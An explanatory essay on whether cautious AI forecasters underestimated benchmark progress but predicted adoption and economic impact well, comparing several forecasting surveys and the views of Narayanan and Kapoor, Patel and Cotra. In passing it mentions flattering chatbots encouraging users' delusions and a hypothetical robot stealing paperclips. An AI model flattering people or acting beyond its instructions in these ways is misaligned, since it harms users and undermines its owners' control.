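# Do Cautious Forecasters Underestimate AI Capability but Get AI Adoption and Impact Right?

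## The question, the forecasters and how their errors are measured

AI forecasting means predicting, with numbers and dates, what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and what effects that use will have. Researchers collect forecasts in surveys and tournaments, define a correct answer in advance, and score the forecasts when the date arrives. The methods come from forecasting tournaments about world politics in the 2010s. Enough questions about AI now have answers to allow a first look at which forecasters were right.

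Some of the people with the best records of forecasting world politics have been poor at forecasting AI's progress on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers score their systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters with top tournament records underestimated this progress by the widest margins in an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. A common defence is that test scores are the wrong measure because what matters is AI's effects in the world, which cautious forecasters predicted better.

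The claim is that cautious forecasters underestimate AI capability but get its adoption and impact about right, or even overestimate them. Either part could be true without the other. Testing the second part also requires checking whether the people who forecast adoption well were cautious forecasters at all.

### Base rates and the status quo

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting probability. If 5 of 50 governments in similar trouble fell in a confidence vote, the starting probability that the next one will fall is 10%, which the forecaster then adjusts for the week's news. Status-quo anchoring is the related habit of starting from the present state, or from the recent rate of change, and adjusting too little. Nobody can tell that the adjustment was too small until the outcome is known, so the same habit looks prudent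 on one question and inflexible on another.

Superforecasters are people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that contest, and the rest earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports error scores for pooled forecasts of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary participants, where lower is better. Typical tournament questions were whether a country would enter a recession within a year or whether an incumbent would win the next election.

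Forecasts of no change are hard to beat on questions like these. Most governments last through any given quarter, and most feared wars do not break out before the question closes. A forecaster who assumes little will change, unless there is good reason to think otherwise, will avoid the most common mistake of overreacting to vivid news. Simple algorithms have the same advantage. In a 2022 tournament described below, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* attributes this partly to rare events that did not happen and to variables that changed slowly.

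Forecasting habits that work for elections may not work for AI benchmarks, where scores have tended to climb fast and in one direction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, warns that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

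A cautious forecaster is anyone whose forecasts stay close to base rates and the status quo. This includes many superforecasters, but also an economist who has never entered a forecasting tournament and expects growth to stay near its trend.

### Capability, adoption and impact

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sorts its questions into five categories. Inputs are drivers of AI progress, such as investment and electricity. Capabilities cover what AI systems can do, adoption covers how widely and intensively people use them, and impacts are effects on society, such as AI incidents or disruption of the labour market. Scenarios combine many outcomes into one picture of the future.

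Most of the argument about cautious forecasters concerns capability, adoption and impact. A typical capability question is how high the best AI model will score by a given date on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. For adoption, the panel's standard example is the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. An impact question might be about the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

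Some quantities don't fit neatly into one category. Revenue counts here as adoption because it reflects what people buy, but it also moves with prices. The panel classes electricity as an input, but the question covers power for running AI as well as for training it, and the power needed to run AI depends on how many people use it.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, comes between a capability's existence and its effect on the economy. If diffusion is slow, a forecaster could be badly wrong about capability and still right about impact. A forecaster could also be right about impact by luck, since someone who expects weak systems that firms adopt quickly may predict the same number of assisted work hours as someone who expects strong systems that firms adopt slowly. Evaluators cannot tell these forecasters apart from the outcome alone, so the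 written reasons behind a forecast matter nearly as much as the number.

### Four forecasting exercises

The oldest of the main exercises is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse the two figures. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

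The tournament was about threats to humanity, and its shorter-run questions included some on progress in AI. Karger explains the procedure in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

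The organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30% (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) and 0.30 for reporting zero.

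Such a bonus doesn't work for questions about the year 2100, so on the long-run questions participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers could reward them for coming close. Karger's team had tried this method on 1,500 members of the public. Those who predicted the answers of a group of superforecasters did about as well as those whose pay depended on the truth, and both did better than people with no incentive. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive written arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

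Karger calls the participants "in many ways a convenience sample". About 500 people applied, research assistants judged who counted as an expert, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. He is less concerned about the dropouts because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds.

A bigger limitation is that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) can test the claim about AI capability but so far provides very little evidence about adoption and impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. These concern weapons, climate technology, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress, but not the use of AI at work. The questions on labour force participation and software's share of US output run to 2030.

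The better source for adoption is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the same institute launched in June 2025. Its first report draws on 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, plus any accuracy prizes. Superforecasters spent longer on each survey, though, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 44 for experts. The panel is still running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth wave, in which respondents updated a forecast from the first wave for the first time.

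Murphy and colleagues compared their respondents with the people they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Reweighting for both differences did not change the headline results. The median expert on the panel expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading labs do, and the superforecasters expect slightly less progress than the experts. Both groups are cautious compared with the lab heads, but that is a loose standard.

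Many of the questions also show respondents a historical baseline, which helps people who do not follow the data but also gives them an anchor. The baseline for work hours was 2%. That figure was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, so the panel had started from about half the revised level.

One LEAP result should be read with caution. In the first wave, the organisers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match at that date. They then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch between the question and the reported result, and another contributor, titotal, explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle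 but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Even asking which verdict the panel will return would produce a different number from asking about progress itself. In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it came and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it did not. That respondent should expect a "rapid" verdict with probability 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Asking for a share of panelists complicates the answer further, because the best answer then depends on whether the organisers penalise squared or absolute errors. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

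The institute corrected the wording of the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger defended the design by arguing that a vote in 2030 can be counted, whereas nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. He added that none of the report's five main findings depends on this question. His defense is fair, and titotal concedes that this is one question of 18. But Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who expected less than that had no lower option to choose.

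The 23% is best left out of any argument about who was right. Questions about a measured quantity are more reliable evidence, because an outside statistic settles them and respondents don't have to guess one another's opinions. Still, the LEAP team threw out one such question, on AI use in school lessons, because too many people had misunderstood it.

The AI Digest survey drew a very different group, 421 volunteers recruited around the end of 2024, mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, entered her forecasts for the end of 2025 on 13 December 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.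 Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

These forecasters are close to the opposite of cautious. Their hits and misses are useful as a comparison, but their successes can't be credited to caution. They forecast five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's own risk ratings, the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) and public concern about technology. The organisers ranked the forecasters afterwards. One flaw is that the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the launch, so early and late respondents did not all start from the same numbers.

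The most recent exercise is about the US economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 401 members of the general public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, and 38 forecasters with strong accuracy records. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The survey includes plain forecasts of growth and employment and, unlike the other exercises, conditional forecasts of what would happen to the economy if AI came to surpass humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. The conditional forecasts separate what people believe about capability from what they believe about its consequences. The survey is a good guide to what economists and superforecasters think, but their accuracy cannot be judged yet because the main forecasts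 are for 2030 and 2050.

Three of these four exercises come from one institute. Their teams overlap, and their superforecasters largely earned the title in the same earlier tournaments, so the three exercises are not independent samples of cautious opinion.

### Measuring a miss

The simplest measure compares the median forecast with the outcome. In LEAP, each respondent gives a middle estimate, as likely to be too high as too low, and the group's forecast is the median of those estimates. Respondents usually also give a 25th and a 75th percentile. If these are honest and well judged, a quarter of outcomes should fall above the 75th percentile, so one such outcome proves little. Ten in a row would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low if the questions were independent, but AI questions seldom are, because a single unexpectedly good model can raise scores on every benchmark at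 once.

When forecasters assign probabilities to several possible outcomes, the natural way to score them is by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If one group gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 25%, and it happened, the result favours the second group by a factor of 2.5. Four independent results like this would together favour the second group by a factor of about 39. If the questions are related, the combined factor is lower by an unknown amount.

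Quantities that can grow many times over need a third measure, the log error, which is the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. In base 2 it counts doublings: −1 means the forecast was half the outcome, 0 means they were equal, and +1 means the forecast was twice the outcome. Percentage errors are lopsided because a forecast of a positive quantity can be 500% too high but never more than 100% too low, so averaging them penalizes overestimates more than underestimates.

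Log error suits revenue better than benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100% and are easier to compare in percentage points. It also makes forecasts of the level of a slow-moving quantity look accurate. Total employment rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year, so almost any reasonable forecast of it has a log error near zero. The fair test for such quantities is whether the forecaster got the change right, or at least did better than a forecast of no change.

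A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of quantity to forecast matters. A forecaster predicts that two series, both now at 100, will still be at 100 in two years.

| Series | Outcome after two years | Forecast | Forecast ÷ outcome | Log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 12% a year | 125 | 100 | 0.80 | −0.33 |
| Doubles every six months | 1,600 | 100 | 0.06 | −4 |

The first forecast is 20% too low, which would look fairly accurate, while the second is too low by a factor of 16. Yet the forecaster did the same thing both times, describing the world as it was exactly two years before the target date. Extending the recent growth rate would have been right in both cases, and would fail only where the rate itself changed.

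A forecaster who always predicts little change would make small errors on statistics that change slowly and much larger errors on those that change quickly. If the slow statistics were about jobs and the fast ones about what AI can do, the forecaster would seem to have good judgement about the economy and bad judgement about AI, without having shown any particular judgement about either.

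## Three views of what the record shows

If cautious forecasters did underestimate benchmark scores but predict AI's economic impact about right, one explanation is that institutions absorb new technology slowly, whatever it can do. Another is that AI systems still lack abilities that employers need and tests don't measure. A third view is that the pattern doesn't exist. Each view has able defenders, but few of them made the forecasts in dispute.

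### Institutions are slow, so caution was right

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that institutions adopt AI slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject the view of AI as a new species whose own development determines what happens to everyone else.

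*AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps that people often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the product's spread through the economy, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example from software. The language model is the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early adoption means individuals making simple apps with it, and full adaptation would be software tailored to each user.

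Benchmarks measure only the method. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. *AI as Normal Technology* treats this score as weak evidence about legal practice. The exam rewards recall, a strength of language models, while the most valuable legal work has no single correct answer. Forecasting questions have the same weakness. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a forecaster could be right without knowing anything about AI's effect on jobs.

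Each step after the method has its own speed limit, and the limits are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this are hard to catch in complex models, which is why regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever the stakes are high.

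Elsewhere the limit is how fast organisations learn. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so developers have to find out what works in each sector, and sometimes in each company. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy stop them from pooling what they learn. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each round.

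Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI is entering an economy where earlier software has already produced many of the easy gains. AI often speeds up tasks that were not holding the work back. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. In law, where the parties compete, faster drafting may only lead both sides to file more.

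The main historical evidence is the economist Paul David's study of the electric motor, which *AI as Normal Technology* recounts. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors were in wide use but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electrifying an existing factory saved them little. The gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Firms across many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

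David's case is good evidence that a useful and widely available technology can fail to raise productivity for decades. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because the lag he describes was between the spread of motors and the rise in output per worker. A forecaster who reasoned from it should have expected flat productivity statistics, but could reasonably have expected use to grow quickly.

Economists in the 2026 survey of AI's economic effects used the same history. In the written reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute summarised, some noted that productivity gains came several decades after electrification, cars and personal computers spread. Others pointed to sectors where human labour is the bottleneck, or to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Spending on computing also comes before any gain in output. Others expected an ageing population,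 lower immigration and trade wars to cancel part of the benefit, and some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The average economist in the survey thought it more likely than not that by 2030 AI would at least be able to finish coding tasks that take a person five days and to run partly autonomous laboratories. Superforecasters were only slightly less confident. Their forecasts for the economy still stayed near trend, so forecasters can be cautious about AI's impact without underrating what it can do.

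#### Objections to the historical argument

An argument from history depends on choosing the right precedents. *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (Robusto, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies in its pace, its reach across mental and physical work, and its "plasticity", meaning how easily people can adapt it to new tasks after release. Robusto estimates the time from main breakthrough to wide adoption at about 70 years for the steam engine, 30 for the electric motor, 12 for the internet and 5 for generative AI.

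Robusto admits that these dates are open to dispute, and the last one is especially generous. It runs from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, to about 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That comes close to counting a product launch as wide adoption. He also cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months, a statistic that Narayanan and Kapoor single out as misleading. In their view, those users were people curious about the product, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million. They write that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

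AI's plasticity, its capacity to learn new kinds of work, is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect people to move from automated tasks to new ones, above all specifying and supervising what AI does. Humans kept the jobs that earlier machines created, often for decades, but Robusto points out that AI might learn the new jobs too. If it did, the history of electricity could still be a good guide to the early years of AI adoption but a poor guide to what happens to employment afterwards.

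Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. It argues that gradual early effects do not make AI the same kind of technology as earlier inventions. That is a reasonable objection to the name "normal technology", but it does not dispute the near-term forecast.

The objection Narayanan and Kapoor have taken most seriously concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, sees it as the crux. They answered in 2025 that the important obstacles lie outside AI systems, so systems cannot remove them by improving their own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded.

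Their latest statements make this concession more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, with self-improvement as his example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure both progress towards self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also report that, in their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones.

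In the same announcement, Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as things to fix. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know how regulators could make testing faster. This is sensible policy, but it makes forecasting harder, because past delays are a less dependable base rate when governments can shorten them.

#### What the theory does for forecasters

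Narayanan and Kapoor did not attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can score them like tournament entries. They do, however, forecast that the status quo will continue in the short term. When the *AI 2027* writers ask what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less willing to credit anyone with foresight about particular effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 that they call "eerily accurate" about the technology but wrong about even the direction of its social effects. He accepted that assessment. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage. Widely predicted election manipulation had not materialised by September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that technical progress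 is easier to predict than social impact. Their theory therefore gives a reason to expect slow change overall, but little reason to trust a cautious forecaster on which changes will come.

It also limits what can count as evidence against them. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough makes their case stronger or weaker. Only evidence about how AI is used, and the consequences of that use, can support or weaken it.

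Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to risk: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Many defences also lie outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails however the sender wrote them. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, a large exception, but expects slow uptake elsewhere to give people time to notice problems and respond.

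### Abilities are missing, so the lag may not last

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees the same gap and attributes it to the models themselves. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that models keep getting "more impressive" at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but "more useful" at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. He describes himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

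Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes about skilled immigrants, who fit into an unfamiliar economy almost at once. An AI with human-level abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones. A firm that had tested one copy of a model could start another knowing what it would get.

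Patel therefore treats low revenue as evidence of limited ability. The world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks firms would spend trillions on software that could replace them. He put the revenue of AI labs four orders of magnitude below that. Three leading companies were taking in about $30 billion a year by then, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, but the correction does not undermine his argument.

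Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next task would need yet another training run. People are valuable because they learn many such judgements from a little feedback, without a training programme for each.

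The behaviour of AI companies partly supports Patel. They pay for specialised practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet, which would waste money if the models were about to learn such things for themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, Patel describes spending more than 100 hours trying to make language models useful for tidying transcripts and choosing clips, simple tasks that should suit them, and rates the results at five out of ten. In a thread reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he also blames the models' limitations, rather than stodgy management, for the failure of America's largest companies to rebuild their work around AI.

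This is fair evidence that models in 2025 lacked something important, but it doesn't show that the missing ability was the main thing slowing adoption. The comparison with immigrants works for learning a job but much less well for being allowed to do it. An immigrant surgeon needs a licence however skilled she is, and a hospital needs to know who is liable when something goes wrong. Coding, which Patel exempts from his complaint about low value, can't settle the matter either, because both explanations predict rapid uptake there. Models are good at coding, but programs are also easy to test, programmers like new tools, and few regulators stand in the way.

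The two explanations also overlap. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a "capability-reliability gap" that keeps AI agents from automating real tasks, and unreliability is both a shortfall in capability and a reason for cautious institutions to reject a system. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. He proposes reaching that range by paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next round of training. That may work for common tasks, but Patel thinks this laborious method cannot pay for itself on the small, local tasks that fill most jobs.

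Patel differs most from Narayanan and Kapoor on what happens next. If the obstacle is a missing ability, adoption could accelerate once developers supply it, and the speed of hiring would be a better base rate than the decades that factories needed to adjust to electricity. Patel also gives a reason people might misjudge the timing. A small share of knowledge workers produce a large share of the value, so people overestimate a model at first when they compare it with the average worker. They may then underestimate the effect of models that match the best workers.

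He thinks companies will make early progress on continual learning and rivals will copy them, but reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. By 2030 he expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. One reader commented on the essay that AI agents could shorten the wait for human-level continual learning just by speeding up the research of the people working on the problem, even if the agents don't learn on the job themselves.

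Patel acknowledges that his own expectations have been wrong. He says that if he had been shown Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, back in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concludes that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised, and that some shifting of the goalposts is justified. He expects to say in 2030 that some further ability is missing. But if he can name a new missing ability whenever models gain the last one, his explanation can account for any delay. To test it, someone would have to predict how much more firms will use, or spend on, a model that learns on the job.

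On this view, cautious forecasters may have been right about adoption and impact so far, but more because AI models were limited than because the forecasters understood institutions. Their success would also be a poor guide to the years after models gain the missing abilities.

### The errors can run the other way

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 don't fit the pattern. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom, which holds that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use. She suspects she made the conventional errors in earlier years, but she had not registered clear predictions then.

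Her result deserves attention because she finished third of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Revenue is also a natural measure of usefulness, since customers don't pay for test scores as such. If an optimist about AI still underestimated their spending, at least one measure of adoption was rising faster than she expected.

The reversal is less clear in the individual forecasts. FrontierMath was an exception to her pattern of overestimates, because OpenAI announced a large jump about a week after she registered her forecast. She also suspects that the survey organisers gave too low a starting figure for revenue, in which case her revenue forecast was only somewhat too low. She overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, so her errors on the two questions furthest from AI research went in opposite directions.

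The wider survey gave similarly mixed results. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, about half the actual figure for revenue, and too high on public concern. It reads the results as largely supporting Patel's remark about impressive and useful models, but offers revenue as a possible counterexample because, judging by sales, models were becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted. The writer admits that the miss on public concern looks like the mistake economists accuse technologists of making, overestimating the importance of their own technology.

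Epoch AI emphasizes that the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, yet still underestimated revenue substantially. Its write-up suggests that AI may be a bigger deal than even the hype implied. Cautious forecasters were probably further off still, but they did not take part, and only their own forecasts can confirm this.

Patel could accept the revenue result without giving up his view. He is comparing the level of revenue with the wages of everyone whose work AI might do, while Cotra's surprise was about growth. Sales can rise several-fold in a year and remain a tiny fraction of those wages. But if growth continues at that rate, the level will soon be high too. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was already $110 billion a year, not far below the hundreds of billions that Patel expected by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask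 what customers were doing with what they bought, which revenue alone doesn't show.

One revenue question in one year is enough to refute the rule that forecasters always overestimate real-world uptake, but not to establish the opposite rule. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation for some of the errors: forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world indicators than for benchmarks. That would make forecasts of adoption less accurate without pushing them consistently up or down.

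### Four points of disagreement

1. How large were the errors about capability, and whose were they? The conventional wisdom needs large errors on the low side. The AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks and Cotra was usually too high, but these were people who expected rapid progress. The claim about cautious forecasters stands or falls on the forecasts of superforecasters and others who stayed near the status quo.

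2. Which forecasts of adoption and impact held up? David's history gives a reason to expect wide use long before any gain in productivity, so forecasts of the two can fail separately. Revenue may diverge from both, since a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. Anyone who says that cautious forecasters got "the real world" right has to say which part of it they forecast.

3. Does the subject of a question explain the errors, or the kind of quantity? Narayanan, Kapoor and Patel all point to a difference between laboratory tests and ordinary work, though they disagree about its cause. The revenue result fits the other possibility, that forecasters go too low on whatever grows quickly, in the laboratory or outside it.

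4. Does risk wait for diffusion? Narayanan and Kapoor think that it mostly does, and Patel's argument implies that the wait could be short once models learn on the job. Cotra gives small probabilities to extreme outcomes by the end of 2026, and the main route she describes runs through automated research inside AI companies, which requires no wider uptake at all. If she is right about that route, a good record on work hours or productivity says little about the chance of catastrophe.

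## Forecasts of AI capability and computing power against outcomes

The best evidence on whether cautious forecasters underrate AI comes from the 2022 tournament, because many superforecasters took part and they finished a month before ChatGPT appeared. Three of its questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

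The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
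| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts did better on all four. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. The true factor is lower, because a single wrong belief about how fast language models would improve could have produced all four misses.

Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions with answers. Superforecasters' scepticism about new technology made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on carbon capture. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

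The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat a rule that extended the current trend.

One AI question in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will depend on one man's opinion, but if he does affirm it, that will count against the superforecasters, since the experts considered it nine times as likely.

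### Benchmark forecasts after ChatGPT

The tournament participants' low forecasts were understandable, since few people had used a capable language model in the summer of 2022. The LEAP panel began three years later, when all its members could try one, but its median forecasts were still too low.

| Question | Median forecasts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
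| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | Reached at the same time |
| Software task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts 60% | Yes, in 2026 |

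The panel's question about FrontierMath covered the first three of its difficulty tiers, where a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on these tiers by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He gives the best score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which means AI passed the 90% threshold more than three years before 2030.

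The test changed between the two scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, released in June 2026, that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, leaving 295. Correct answers could be marked wrong on the old version, so some of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from the corrections, and the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the panelists presumably assumed that the problems were sound, so the corrected version is closer to the test they thought they were forecasting. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

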